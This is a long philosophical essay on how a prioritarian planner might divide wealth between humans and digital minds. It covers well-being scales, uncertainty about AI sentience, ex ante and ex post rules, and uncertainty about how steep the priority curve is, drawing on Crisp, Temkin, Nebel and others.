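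Even after we agree on a theory, we still need to decide which level counts as zero. This choice matters a great deal on an Atkinson curve, because priority weights depend on the ratios between levels. At γ = 1, a unit for someone at level 10 has 1,000 times the weight of a unit for someone at level 10,000. If we move the zero point down by 100, their levels become 110 and 10,100, and the ratio of the weights drops to about 92.

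The effect on the division of wealth can be even greater. In the two-party case with γ = 1 and k = 1,000, the human gets half of the 100 units of wealth if both parties start from zero welfare, but only 0.05% if both lives are already worth 100 units of welfare. The same change in starting point leaves her with nothing at γ = ½, but only lowers her share from 97% to 94% at γ = 2.

A Kolm–Pollak curve avoids this problem if everyone's zero moves by the same amount, but it doesn't protect against a mistake about one party. If we put the digital mind's level 100 units too high compared with the human's, at α = 0.02 we overstate the human's relative weight by a factor of about 7.4. Such mistakes are easy to imagine, because people have some sense of when a human life is barely worth living but no comparable experience of a life without hunger, boredom or ageing.

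The size of a unit may be just as hard to establish. Suppose we believe that k is 1,000, but the digital mind's units are worth only a tenth of ours, so k is actually 100. The right share for the human is then 1% instead of 0.1% at γ = ½, and 91% instead of 97% at γ = 2. At γ = 1 it is half in both cases, so a planner who is confident that γ = 1 can divide the wealth without knowing k.

Preferences alone don't provide a common unit. In the standard theory of choice, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, we can infer how strongly an agent wants something from the gambles it would accept to get it. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this method compares an agent's preferences only with one another. We can multiply all its utilities by a million, or add a million to each, without changing any of its choices.

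Some theorists respond by giving each agent's preferences equal weight. One simple method sets each agent's worst outcome at 0 and best at 100. A digital mind halfway up its range would then be as well off as a human halfway up hers. This removes the human advantage, as fortune does. Shulman and Bostrom note that such methods mostly rule out beings with superhumanly strong preferences. But they object that a digital thermostat might get the same weight as a complex mind, and that these methods ignore the emotions we normally use to judge how much someone wants something.

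### Is the priority curve only a change of units?

The philosopher John Broome questions whether prioritarianism is really a different view from utilitarianism. Suppose a human has a well-being level of 100 and a digital mind has a level of 10,000. A square-root prioritarian says that the mind has a hundred times as much well-being as the human, but that each additional unit matters less at higher levels, so the human's life contributes 10 and the mind's contributes 100. A utilitarian could say that we measured wrongly and that the two levels are really 10 and 100. If she adds up well-being on this new scale, she ranks every outcome exactly as the prioritarian does.

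The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the prioritarian's reply that the two scales make different claims about the size of benefits. If one individual rises from 1 to 4 and another from 100 to 121, the original scale shows gains of 3 and 21, while the square-root scale shows a gain of 1 for each. At most one scale can be right about whether the second individual gained more, and we should decide which by asking what well-being is, without adjusting the answer to fit a moral ranking. Once we have an independent measure of well-being, adding up well-being and adding up its square roots are different theories.

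How convincing this is depends on whether such a measure exists. One seems to exist for some kinds of digital advantage. Ten subjective years of equally pleasant experience plausibly contain ten times as much pleasure as one year, whatever we believe about priority. If a fast digital mind gets a thousand such years while a human gets one, a prioritarian can say that the digital mind has a thousand times as much well-being, in a sense that a utilitarian would also accept.

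Intensity is harder to measure, because there is no agreed way to test whether one pleasure is a thousand times as intense as another or only thirty times. Shulman and Bostrom consider the idea that pleasure reaches its maximum when it takes up all of a mind's attention, though they find it plausible that a larger mind could contain more of such an experience. If the only evidence of intensity is how much we would sacrifice to produce the pleasure, a prioritarian who calls it a thousand times as intense but gives it less weight may have no remaining disagreement with a utilitarian who calls it about thirty times as intense.

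A prioritarian and a utilitarian who disagree about how resources affect well-being could still agree on how to divide the wealth. At γ = 1, a prioritarian who thinks that a digital mind's well-being rises in proportion to its resources gives half to the human and half to the mind. A utilitarian who thinks that each party's well-being rises with the logarithm of its resources does the same.

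## What if we are unsure that digital minds feel anything?

Even with a perfect scale of well-being, a planner might not know whether a digital system has any. If the system isn't sentient, meaning that nothing feels good or bad to it, wealth spent on its well-being helps nobody. McClelland (2026) describes the dilemma in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*. If we treat sentient systems as insentient, we could cause suffering on an industrial scale, but if we treat insentient systems as sentient, we waste resources that could have gone to beings who do feel.

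In 2023, David Chalmers suggested that 5–10% might be a reasonable estimate of the chance that the language models of the time were conscious (cited by Mogensen, Saad and Butlin in *Digital Minds*). *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) works through two illustrative sets of assumptions about near-future systems, which imply chances of about 2% and 22.5% that such systems have welfare because they are sentient. The calculations below mostly use 10%.

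### Before or after the dice fall

Prioritarians have two main ways to handle risk. Ex post prioritarianism applies the priority curve to each individual's well-being in each possible outcome, adds up the results within each outcome, and averages those totals, weighted by probability. Ex ante prioritarianism calculates each individual's expected well-being, then applies the curve and adds up the results.

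An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how they differ. Two states of the world are equally likely, and a planner can choose between a gamble and a certain outcome for Carlie and Dave.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | Expected well-being of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | Carlie 80, Dave 20 | Carlie 20, Dave 80 | 50 |
| Sure thing | Carlie 50, Dave 50 | Carlie 50, Dave 50 | 50 |

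Any prioritarian thinks that 50 and 50 is a better outcome than 80 and 20. The sure thing therefore has the better outcome in both states, which makes it the better option according to a principle called State Dominance. This conflicts with Ex Ante Pareto, the principle that two options are equally good if everyone's expected well-being is the same in both, and that an option is better if it raises someone's expected well-being and lowers nobody's.

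The conflict gets sharper if the sure thing gives each person only 49. On the square-root curve, its outcome is still better in both states (14 versus about 13.4), although Carlie and Dave would each expect more from the gamble. No prioritarian rule can satisfy both principles. The ex post rule satisfies only State Dominance, and the ex ante rule satisfies only Ex Ante Pareto. Utilitarians can satisfy both because they value an 80-20 split the same as an equal split of the same total.

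### A 10% chance of sentience

Return to one human, one digital mind and 100 units of wealth, with k at 1,000, and let p be the chance that the digital mind is sentient. On the ex post rule, another unit of wealth for the digital mind does as much good as before if it is sentient and none otherwise, so its claim shrinks to p times what it was. The best division becomes

r_h / r_s = (1/p)^(1/γ) × k^((γ−1)/γ).

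On the ex ante rule, the digital mind's expected well-being is p × k × r_s. The planner treats it like a mind that is certainly sentient but only p × k times as efficient as the human, which here means 100 times:

r_h / r_s = (p × k)^((γ−1)/γ).

| Steepness γ | Human share if sentience is certain | Ex post, 10% chance | Ex ante, 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 50% | 90.9% | 50% |
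| 2 | 96.9% | 99.0% | 90.9% |

A utilitarian would give the system everything on either rule, and would continue to do so until the chance of sentience fell to 0.1%.

Under the ex post rule, doubt about whether digital minds feel anything always helps the human, but how much the exact chance matters depends on γ. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* has two figures for that chance, 2% and 22.5%. A square-root planner gives the human 71% of the wealth at the first figure and 2% at the second, while a planner with γ = 2 gives 99.6% and 98.5%. McClelland argues that any estimate of the chance that an AI is conscious has a sizeable margin of error, and that better tests won't shrink it much because consciousness is so hard to study scientifically. If so, the square-root planner has little guidance on how to divide the wealth, while the planner with γ = 2 can almost ignore the uncertainty.

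McClelland suggests asking the easier question of whether a system has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. If it has none, we can rule out sentience without settling whether it is conscious. A planner could then leave such systems out of the division, but still wouldn't know how much to give the rest.

### When doubt strengthens a claim

Oddly, the digital mind's share of the wealth in the ex ante column rises as its chance of being sentient falls. At γ = 2, it gets 3.1% if it is certainly sentient and 9.1% if it probably isn't.

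| Chance of sentience | Digital mind's share, ex ante, γ = 2 | Digital mind's share, ex post, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.1% |
| One in a hundred million | 99.7% | 0.0003% |

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* allows that a one in a hundred million chance that a system feels anything might be low enough to ignore. The ex ante planner would give a system with that chance nearly all the wealth, then take it all back on becoming certain that the system felt nothing.

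As in the earlier result about efficiency, the ex ante rule treats doubt about sentience as a loss of efficiency, which strengthens a claim when γ is above 1. A Kolm–Pollak curve, whose weight stays finite at zero, avoids the most extreme cases, but doubt can still strengthen a claim. With α = 0.02, the digital mind's wealth rises from 0.4 units when sentience is certain to 3.3 at a 10% chance and 50 at 0.1%, then falls to zero at 0.01%.

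Whether this refutes the ex ante rule depends on whether an insentient system has a life at level zero or no welfare at all. A patient with a 10% chance of a good life and a 90% chance of a life at level zero has dreadful prospects, and a prioritarian might well give her more than someone with the same illness and better odds. The rule treats the digital system like this patient. But an insentient system isn't living a life at level zero. McClelland, who assumes that only sentient beings matter morally, says that it has no welfare to consider. Parfit similarly thought that we should not count possible people who never exist among the badly off.

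So an insentient system should count as no one. The ex post rule needs this too when γ is 1 or more, because an individual at zero would contribute minus infinity. With a 90% chance that the system feels nothing, every division would have an expected value of minus infinity and the planner couldn't rank them. If the system counts as no one when it feels nothing, she leaves it out of the sum in that state. The critical level makes no difference, since dividing the wealth doesn't affect whether the system is sentient.

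The ex ante rule is harder to fix. Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, notes that the rule may need adjusting for individuals who exist in only some outcomes, and that assigning them an expected well-being requires a controversial comparison between existence and non-existence. One repair is to calculate the digital mind's expected well-being if it is sentient, apply the priority curve to that, and multiply the result by the probability of sentience. Here this gives the same shares as the ex post rule.

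The repaired rule and the ex post rule divide wealth differently only if the planner is also unsure how well off a sentient system would be. Suppose that k, if the system is sentient, is equally likely to be 100 or 1,900. At γ = 2, the repaired rule still gives the human 99.0%, because it uses the average k of 1,000. The ex post rule gives her 97.8%, because it puts more weight on the possibility that the digital mind gets little from its wealth. This difference is much smaller than the one in the table.

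### Does the ex post rule ignore prudence?

The best-known objection to the ex post rule comes from Otsuka and Voorhoeve's *Why it matters that some are worse off than others* (2009). In the encyclopedia's version, Anandi will develop either a severe or a slight impairment, with equal chances, and her doctor must treat her before anyone knows which. One treatment would leave her at well-being level 4 if the impairment is severe and 7 if it is slight. The other would leave her at 2 if it is severe and 10 if it is slight. The second gives her higher expected well-being, 6 against 5.5, but a planner who applies the ex post rule to the square root of well-being prefers the first, by 2.32 to 2.29. Otsuka and Voorhoeve object that, because the choice affects nobody else, the doctor has a good justification for giving Anandi the second treatment as the better bet for her.

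Parfit replied that when we choose for someone without knowing her wishes, we may have to be more cautious than she would have to be for herself. Other prioritarians apply the ex post rule only when people's interests conflict. One could also hold that a prospect's value to someone is her expected priority-weighted well-being rather than her expected well-being, in which case the ex post rule satisfies Ex Ante Pareto.

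A planner dividing wealth between a human and a digital system doesn't need to settle this objection. The justification offered to Anandi works because the person who bears the risk is also the one who might gain from it. Here the human gives up wealth so that someone else might benefit, and if the system feels nothing, the wealth was not a good bet for anyone. The objection would matter more for a choice that affected only one digital mind, known to be sentient, such as whether to install an update with uncertain effects on its well-being.

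Gustafsson shows that the ex ante rule can also conflict with prudence when choices come in sequence. His argument can be illustrated with a coin toss that decides which of Alice and Bob is lucky. After the toss, the planner can leave both at 50, or put the lucky one at 80 and the other at 22. No uncertainty remains at that point, so a square-root planner chooses equality on either rule. But before the toss, each person can expect 51 if the planner will choose the unequal outcome, and only 50 if she will choose equality. An ex ante planner who follows her rule at every step therefore gives both of them worse prospects than they could have had, which the rule was supposed to prevent.

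Something similar happens if a test will reveal whether the digital system is sentient before the planner has to divide the wealth. An ex ante planner with γ = 2, still counting insentience as level zero, would plan to give the system about 31% if the test is positive. The share is that large because the human gets everything if the test is negative, so she can already expect to do well. Once the positive result arrives, the planner would want to give the system only 3.1%. An ex post planner would plan on 3.1% from the start and have no reason to change the plan.

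### If there may be nobody to complain

In *Priority, Not Equality, for Possible People*, Nebel (2017) tries to respect the justification offered to Anandi without extending it to cases where it doesn't belong. In his main example, either Ann or Bob will come into existence, with equal chances. One policy puts whoever exists at level 49. The other puts Ann at 0 if she exists, or Bob at slightly more than 98 if he does. If Ann were going to exist either way and face both possible outcomes herself, we could tell her that the second policy was the better bet. But we can't justify it to her that way, because only Bob could get the good outcome.

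The same reasoning applies to two digital systems when exactly one of them is sentient and nobody knows which. Spending almost everything on the second system might produce slightly more expected well-being. But if the first system is the sentient one, it receives almost nothing, and the higher expected total does not compensate it for that.

Nebel proposes that we choose the option with the weakest complaints, after discounting each complaint by the chance that it arises. A person has a complaint if she would have been better off under another option and our choice wasn't the best bet for her, considering only the outcomes in which she exists. Her complaint is stronger the more she loses and the worse off she is. People who never exist have no complaints.

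In the division of wealth, the human will certainly exist to complain about whatever she doesn't get, but there is only a 10% chance that the digital mind will. Nebel gives no formula for the strength of a complaint. If we measure it by the loss of priority-weighted well-being, discount each complaint by the probability that someone exists to make it, and add up the results, the best division is the ex post one, which gives the human 9.1% of the wealth at γ = ½ and 99.0% at γ = 2. A planner can therefore accept what Otsuka and Voorhoeve say about Anandi and still use the ex post shares here.

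The two views differ if the planner can change the chance of sentience. Suppose a redesign would make the system certain to be sentient and happy. An ex post prioritarian would treat this like creating a new mind, which is an improvement if the mind's life is above the critical level. On Nebel's view, a system that never becomes sentient has no complaint about being left as it is. A sentient system would have a complaint about any wealth that went to the human instead, so the redesign would make complaints more likely.

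### Uncertainty about γ

The planner may be as unsure about γ as she is about sentience. To separate the two problems, suppose that the digital mind is certainly sentient and that she thinks γ is equally likely to be ½ or 2. The human should get 0.1% of the wealth if γ is ½ and 96.9% if it is 2.

She could take an average, but the result depends on what she averages. If she averages the two human shares, the human gets 48.5%. If she averages the two values of γ, she gets 1.25, which gives the human 80%. If she averages the two ratios of the human's wealth to the digital mind's, the human gets 94%. None of these methods takes into account how bad a mistake would be under each value of γ.

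Maximising expected moral value does take this into account. For each division, she would weight the moral value under each curve by how likely she thinks that curve is to be right, then add the results. She needs a common scale to do this, because a unit of moral value on the square-root curve has no natural equivalent on the curve −1/w. She might set the scale by choosing a level of well-being at which one more unit of well-being adds the same moral value on both curves.

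| Level at which the two curves agree | Human share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 97% |

Prioritarianism does not determine which level to use. If the curves agree at a high level, the steep one gives enormous weight to gains at human levels and can control the answer even when the planner hardly believes in it. If they agree at 10,000, a 1% credence in γ = 2 raises the human share from 0.1% to about 49%. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) proves a general version of this problem. For any credence below one half, however small, a theory held with only that credence could dictate the ranking of the options.

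However, steep curves don't always have the most influence on the division. Moral value has a ceiling at γ = 2, so the differences in value between divisions become tiny in a rich world, while on the square-root curve they keep growing. With a trillion units of wealth instead of 100, the human share is about 0.1% on all three scales in the table.

A planner could avoid choosing a scale by looking for a split that isn't terrible at any plausible γ. Splits can be compared using the earlier measure, the amount of wealth that would be as good if divided in the best way. An even split is as good as the best division of 53% of the wealth at both γ = ½ and γ = 2, and does better at every value in between. Any other split does worse at one end, so the even split is the safest. If the range also includes utilitarianism, the safest human share barely changes, to 48.5%. If the digital mind has only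 a 10% chance of being sentient, the safest human share under the ex post rule is about 64% for γ between ½ and 2. At either end of that range, this split is as good as the best division of roughly 66% of the wealth.

This method does not account for how likely each γ is. A planner who is 99% sure that γ is ½ would divide the wealth the same way as one who is 99% sure that it is 2, as long as each still considers the other value plausible.

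## How much priority to well-off humans can be defended?

To look for a division that isn't terrible at any plausible γ, a planner needs to know which values of γ are plausible. Nebel and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibration Dilemmas in the Ethics of Distribution*, point out that most philosophers want a view somewhere between utilitarianism and absolute priority for the worst off, but have said surprisingly little about where. One way to narrow the range is to work out what each value implies and ask whether we can believe those implications.

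### The price of a steep curve

If a digital mind is a thousand times better off than a human, then on an Atkinson curve a small gain for the human has 1,000^γ times the moral value of an equal gain for the mind. The right-hand column of the table gives this figure. The middle column gives the largest loss that a planner would accept for one person at level 100 to raise another from 100 to 101.

| Steepness γ | Largest acceptable loss between equals | Weight of a unit for the human, relative to the mind |
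|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.995 | 32 |
| 1 | 0.990 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.980 | 1,000,000 |
| 5 | 0.952 | 1,000,000,000,000,000 |

The planners in the middle column are hard to tell apart. A square-root planner and one with γ = 2 differ by 0.015 of a unit, too little for anyone's intuition to detect. But they differ by a factor of about 32,000 when they compare the human with the digital mind. We can therefore learn almost nothing about how to treat digital minds from thinking about people whose lives are roughly equally good.

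Nebel and Stefánsson turn this into a dilemma. Suppose you prefer two people at level 100 to one at 99.05 and the other at 101. The preference seems mild, since it gives up only 0.05 units of total well-being to help the worse-off person. But if your ranking never changes when everyone's well-being is multiplied by the same number, as on an Atkinson curve, you must also refuse to let one person fall from 100 to 80, however much the other would gain. Nebel and Stefánsson find the first judgement reasonable and the second unreasonable, but a prioritarian with such a ranking can't accept the first without the second.

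A second version of the argument uses years of happy life. Suppose two people have equally long lives, and you would never take half a year from one to give the other a whole year, however long their lives were. Then each further year must count less than half as much as the year before it, so even an unlimited extension beyond 100 years is worth less than twice the half-year just before 100.

Nebel and Stefánsson suspect that we should reject prioritarianism if we reject utilitarianism. But some prioritarians can avoid the dilemma without giving up their view. On an Atkinson curve, the mild preference in the first version requires a γ of about 5.3. A planner with γ = 2 doesn't have that preference, because she would accept a loss of up to 0.98 to raise the other person by one unit. She only has to accept that 99.05 and 101 is slightly better than 100 and 100, which doesn't seem difficult.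 The dilemma is a good reason to avoid very steep curves, but it doesn't help us choose between γ = ½ and γ = 2.

### When the human already lives well

On an Atkinson curve, only the ratio between two levels matters, so the table applies whether the human is destitute or flourishing. Suppose one unit is a year of good life, and the human will have 80 such years and the digital mind 80,000. The next table shows how much extra life for the digital mind would be as good as a little extra life for the human.

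| Extra life for the human | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 32 days | 2.7 years | 2,800 years |
| One year | 32 years | 1,000 years | No amount is enough |

At γ = 2, about 29 more days for the human would morally outweigh everything the mind could ever gain above its present level.

We normally associate priority for the worse off with people who are hungry, ill or poor, but here the worse-off person has eighty good years and would like another month. A prioritarian can answer that the month still matters more when it goes to someone with less, and that eighty years is short compared with what a life could be. But a million-to-one weighting seems much less compelling here than it would if the human had only eight years.

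### A utility monster in reverse

Under a steep priority curve, nearly everything can go to a party that gains almost nothing from it. This is the opposite of Nozick's utility monster, which takes everything because it gains so much. In the earlier example of a human close to her ceiling, a planner with γ = 2 gave her three-quarters of a trillion units of wealth, which improved her life by less than a millionth of a unit.

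*Negative Utility Monsters* describes a case that is easily confused with that of well-off humans. In its example, we must allocate a great pile of resources that nobody owns yet, and one possible recipient is a long-lived being that cannot be killed and is in immense pain at every moment. Its interests could outweigh those of everyone else. The paper suggests that utilitarians have less reason to be embarrassed about their answer here than in Nozick's case. But this being is suffering and has a great deal to gain, so sympathy for it doesn't carry over to a human who has a good life and can barely use more wealth.

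The simplest reply is to accept only a modest γ. On the square-root curve, a unit for the human outweighs 32 units for the mind, which is a strong but not absurd preference. But with a modest γ, the original monster problem returns. In *The Monstrous Conclusion*, Stroppa considers the claim that for any population, however large and happy, there is a better one that consists of a single sufficiently well-off individual. He finds this deeply counterintuitive. He is comparing different possible populations, so nobody loses anything to the monster, and we can't blame theft or inequality for the bad result. With a critical level of zero, a square-root prioritarian has to agree that one being at any level above 10^24 would be better than a hundred billion people at level 100.

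Stroppa's remedy is a curve with a ceiling, so that one individual's life can keep getting better forever without its moral value ever passing some limit. Atkinson curves have such a ceiling when γ is above 1, but it is very low. At γ = 2 with a critical level of 1, two people at level 2 are better than one being at any level. Even at γ = 1.01, 23 people at level 100 are better than any single being. Stroppa's view requires only that some population be better than every possible monster, which is a much weaker condition.

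Stroppa concedes that any ceiling brings a form of absolute priority. For any benefit to anyone, such as the human's extra year in the table above, there is some level of well-being so high that no gain to an individual at that level, however large, could matter more than that benefit. He accepts this as the lesser evil and asks whether, when deciding to feed a hungry child, we need to know how much Scrooge McDuck could gain from the same resources. Most of us would say no. But the example supports absolute priority for a hungry child, and someone with eighty good years behind her is closer to McDuck than to the child.

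A third reply is to let the weights level off, so that the human's advantage never exceeds a fixed ratio. *Sufficiency or Priority?* sets out a related view on which priority shrinks continuously to zero as a person approaches a threshold, and nobody above the threshold has any. Exchange rates of a million to one then never arise for people who live well. But how steeply the weight falls below the threshold still matters. Nebel and Stefánsson show that if, at every level up to 100, you would refuse to take three-quarters of a unit from one person to give a whole unit to someone equally well off, you must prefer a world with everyone at 75 to one with half the people at 55 and half at 1.67 million. This holds even if your weights stop falling at 100.

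Stroppa argues against priority weights that level off as people become better off. Suppose it is better to take 101 units from someone at level 1,000 in order to give 100 to someone at level 10. He thinks a real prioritarian should say the same about taking 101 units from someone at 100,000 to give 100 to someone at 1,000, and so on at ever higher levels. Each step wastes about 1% of what the better-off person loses, and a long enough chain will justify a sacrifice of any size. Someone whose weights level off has to reject one of these steps and admit that she gives the moderately blissful no real priority over the extremely blissful.

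However, justifying a thousandfold sacrifice takes 695 of these steps, each of which multiplies the level of well-being by a hundred. A thousandfold gap in well-being covers only one and a half steps. An Atkinson curve with a γ of 0.004 would satisfy Stroppa's example at every level, but it gives a human only about 3% more weight than a mind a thousand times better off. So a prioritarian can keep some priority at every level, as Stroppa asks, without giving well-off humans meaningful protection.

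### Does compassion give out?

Roger Crisp thinks priority should stop altogether once people live well enough. In *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (Crisp 2003), he imagines a choice between two gifts of fine wine. One would raise the well-being of ten Rich people from 80 to 82, and the other would raise the well-being of ten thousand Super-rich people from 90 to 92. Crisp thinks it would be absurd to favour the Rich.

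A prioritarian can agree with Crisp that the wine should go to the Super-rich, because their ten thousand gains easily outweigh ten gains to the Rich. At γ = 2, giving it to the Super-rich does about 800 times as much good. Crisp's more important claim is that there is nothing to be said for favouring the Rich even when the two groups are the same size. A planner with γ = 2 would disagree, and would count the Rich's gain about 26% more heavily.

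His explanation is that we give priority out of compassion. He imagines an impartial spectator who puts herself in everyone's position and feels more concern for people the worse off they are, but only while they are badly off. Once people's lives are sufficiently good, she still wants them to benefit but doesn't mind which of them does. She gives absolute priority to nontrivial benefits for people below that level.

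Crisp then asks whether this level depends on what kinds of life are possible. If the spectator knows of trillions of beings far better off than anyone on Earth, she might conclude that even the residents of Beverly Hills have too little. Crisp finds the question hard, but his intuition is that no being needs more than about eighty very good years, and that fewer would probably be enough.

If Crisp is right, the human with eighty good years has no special claim against the digital mind, and an extra year should go to whichever would gain more from it. A human who has had only forty good years does have a special claim, because she is still below the threshold. Like the sufficientist views described earlier, Crisp's view would secure her a good life but not any particular share of a rich world's wealth.

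Much depends on the threshold. In Crisp's example, the threshold is 25, and raising one person from 22 to 24 is better than raising any number of people from 26 to 100. He thinks this is less implausible than it looks, because there is something special about helping a person who still warrants compassion. The same threshold applies to animals. If it were 5, a contented dog at level 3 would take precedence over a thousand humans at level 6 who were in considerable pain. Crisp says he is prepared to take that view seriously, though he mentions the alternative of measuring each being against its own possibilities.

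### Lives of 100 and 300 years

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Nils Holtug's reply to Crisp, an example about very long lives. In the example, well-being is proportional to length of life, and a life of 100 years reaches Crisp's threshold. Half the population will live for 100 years and the other half for 300, but distributing a life-prolonging drug differently would let everyone live for 200. Nobody falls below the threshold either way, and the total is the same, so Crisp should be indifferent. Holtug thinks the equal outcome is better. If he is right, either compassion applies however well off people are, or it is a poor guide to justice.

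Many people will agree with him about the drug. But since the total doesn't change, any γ above zero gives his answer, even one far too small to help humans. A harder question is how short the equal lives could become before we should prefer the unequal ones. The table gives this break-even length, first for Holtug's case and then for one in which the luckier half live 100,000 years.

| Steepness γ | Half live 100 years, half 300 | Half live 100 years, half 100,000 |
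|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 years | 50,050 years |
| 0.5 | 187 years | 26,600 years |
| 1 | 173 years | 3,160 years |
| 2 | 150 years | 200 years |

A reasonable person might accept any figure in the first column. In the second column, a planner with γ = 2 would cut 100,000-year lives to just over 200 years so that the other half could also live that long. Someone could find 150 years perfectly fair in Holtug's case and still recoil from this. His example gives good reason to think that some priority remains at a hundred good years, but it can't justify a steep priority curve across a thousandfold gap.

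We may instead be reacting to the unfairness in his example, where half the population get a third as much life as their neighbours through no fault of their own. If so, the example supports egalitarians more than prioritarians.

In *Sufficient Level and Beverly Hills*, Cholewa tries to accommodate both reactions. He varies the details of Crisp's wine case to see how our intuitions change, then proposes two thresholds, one fixed and objective like Crisp's and the other movable and based on relative fairness. A human with eighty good years could then be above the first threshold but below the second once digital minds were living for millennia.

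### What could surveys tell us?

Asking many people might be better than relying on a few philosophers' intuitions. Researchers usually describe a transfer of money from richer to poorer people in which some of the money is lost, like water from a leaky bucket, and ask how large a loss respondents would tolerate. The more they tolerate, the more averse they are to inequality.

What the answers measure is aversion to inequality of income, which mixes the diminishing utility of money with priority for the worse off. Suppose well-being rises with income c as c^(1−η), where η (eta) is between 0 and 1 and measures how quickly extra money stops helping. The moral value of a further dollar then falls as c^−ε, with

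ε = η + γ × (1−η).

A leaky-bucket question can at best reveal ε. If ε is 0.75, γ could be 0.75 (when η is 0), 0.5 (when η is 0.5) or zero (when η is 0.75). In the last case the respondent is a utilitarian, and her answer would not support giving a human priority over a digital mind that turns wealth into well-being without limit.

Economists face the same ambiguity when they decide how much less a benefit should count if it goes to richer people in the future. The number they use can reflect the diminishing value of money, concern for poorer generations, or both. Experts who estimate that number are therefore not estimating γ, even if the two values are similar.

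Survey questions about health are better evidence than questions about money, because a year of healthy life is a more direct measure of well-being than a dollar. But human lives don't differ enough in length to settle how much weight to give benefits to a being with a thousand times as much well-being. Suppose respondents compare people who will have 64 healthy years with people who will have 80, and on average give an extra year for the first group 1.25 times the weight. On an Atkinson curve, this means that γ is 1. If the survey could be off by 10% in either direction, the true weight is between 1.125 and 1.375, and γ is between about 0.53 and 1.43. A benefit to a human could then get anywhere from about 38 to 19,000 times the weight of the same benefit to a digital mind a thousand times better off.

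Even this assumes that the curve keeps the same shape far above any human life, which no comparison between humans can establish. A survey could ask directly about dividing resources between people and sentient AI systems, but the answers would also reflect loyalty to our own species and doubts about whether the systems feel anything. The questions would have to separate these from priority. One way would be to show respondents the same numbers twice, once for a human and a digital mind and once for two digital minds at different levels of well-being. If respondents gave the worse-off party a much larger share only when it was human, they would be favouring humans rather than the worse off.

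Nebel and Stefánsson note that a prioritarian can dismiss their dilemmas by saying that nobody has trustworthy intuitions about quantities of well-being. But prioritarians can choose γ only by judgement, so this defence would leave them unable to justify any particular amount of priority.

### Should the human get any extra weight?

A utilitarian avoids all these exchange rates by giving every unit of well-being the same weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the underlying principle that when one person would gain from a choice and another would lose, the choice should favour whoever has more at stake. Any ranking that depends only on well-being, treats individuals impartially and satisfies this principle must be utilitarian. The principle is most attractive when both parties live well. If a month means little to a contented human and a century means a great deal to a contented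 digital mind, it is hard to say what is wrong with giving the digital mind the century.

Another utilitarian argument, which the economist John Harsanyi made famous, is based on what you would choose if you had an equal chance of being anyone. In the case with 100 units of wealth and k at 1,000, if the digital mind got everything, you would have an even chance of 100,000 units of well-being or none, for an average of 50,000. Under the best division at γ = 2, you would have an even chance of about 97 or 3,065, for an average of about 1,580. If you only wanted to maximise your expected well-being, you would give everything to the digital mind.

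Few people would find that gamble easy, and prioritarians can use this to support their view. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if a chooser sensibly gives further gains less weight the better off she would already be, she will rank outcomes exactly as some prioritarian does. Prioritarians can also deny that the imaginary gamble has anything to do with justice. The human who ends up with nothing never had a chance of being the digital mind, so the good odds are no comfort to her.

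*Utilitarianism or Prioritarianism?* (2015) shows how close the choice between the two views can be. One thought experiment draws its author towards prioritarianism, but he concludes from two others that he must reject the view and explain away the first intuition.

The utilitarian has the stronger case about the eighty-year-old's extra month, but the weaker one about someone who would get no life worth having. Yet utilitarianism must treat the two cases alike whenever the possible gains are the same size. If a digital mind would gain slightly more from some resources than a human in misery would, the digital mind gets them, however well off it already is. A prioritarian can disagree about the person in misery and still nearly agree about the month, by giving gains much more weight when they go to the very badly off and letting that weight level off as wellbeing rises.

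### Being worse off than others

In *Egalitarianism Defended* (Temkin 2003), Larry Temkin argues that it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own, and that this gives us a reason to favour them however good their lives are. He thinks that both Crisp and the prioritarians have missed this unfairness.

Temkin's example concerns his two daughters, Andrea and Becky. Both have wonderful lives, but Andrea's is a little better in every way, and she is lucky enough to find a $20 bill on every weekly walk. Becky takes the same paths and never finds one. If Temkin spotted a bill while out with them, he would hide it under his foot until Andrea had passed, and let Becky find it. He agrees with Crisp that Becky needs no compassion, but he would do it because Andrea has more only through luck.

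Temkin then varies the rest of the world. In one version, the sisters are by far the best-off people alive. In another, their lives are the same but they are by far the worst off. A prioritarian has to say that a windfall for Becky would be equally good in both. Temkin thinks it would be better in the second, where she has less than nearly everyone else. Humans with excellent lives in a world of ecstatic digital minds would be in much the same position as the sisters in the second version, and Temkin's view gives them a claim that doesn't depend on a steep priority curve.

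The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case of Temkin's, in which space travellers can divert a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet. He holds that they should make a larger personal sacrifice to do so if the inhabitants are the worst off in the universe than if they are the best off, even though the benefit and the inhabitants' own level are the same in both cases. Prioritarians can reply that the benefit is equally valuable in both cases, but that when the inhabitants are the best off, we have reason to regret being unable to send the asteroid to people at a lower level.

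Crisp's reply, *Egalitarianism and Compassion* (2003), offers another explanation of the walk. Finding money would be a novelty for Becky, so she would probably enjoy it more than Andrea would. Crisp then changes the story so that Temkin can't get the bill to Becky, but can kick it into a stream before Andrea finds it. Temkin's view implies that there is some reason to kick it, which Crisp finds impossible to accept. This is a small-scale version of the Levelling Down Objection.

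Temkin has to say that kicking the bill away would make the world better in one way. He would not have to recommend it, since he holds that any reasonable egalitarian cares about things besides equality.

Temkin's view also makes humans' claim depend on how the gap came about. He doesn't think it unfair when parents or citizens freely and rationally sacrifice so that their descendants will be better off than they are. If people knowingly chose to create digital minds with better lives than their own, they might have no complaint about being worse off. Neighbours who had no say, and children born afterwards, could still have one. A prioritarian would give all these people the same priority if they were equally well off.
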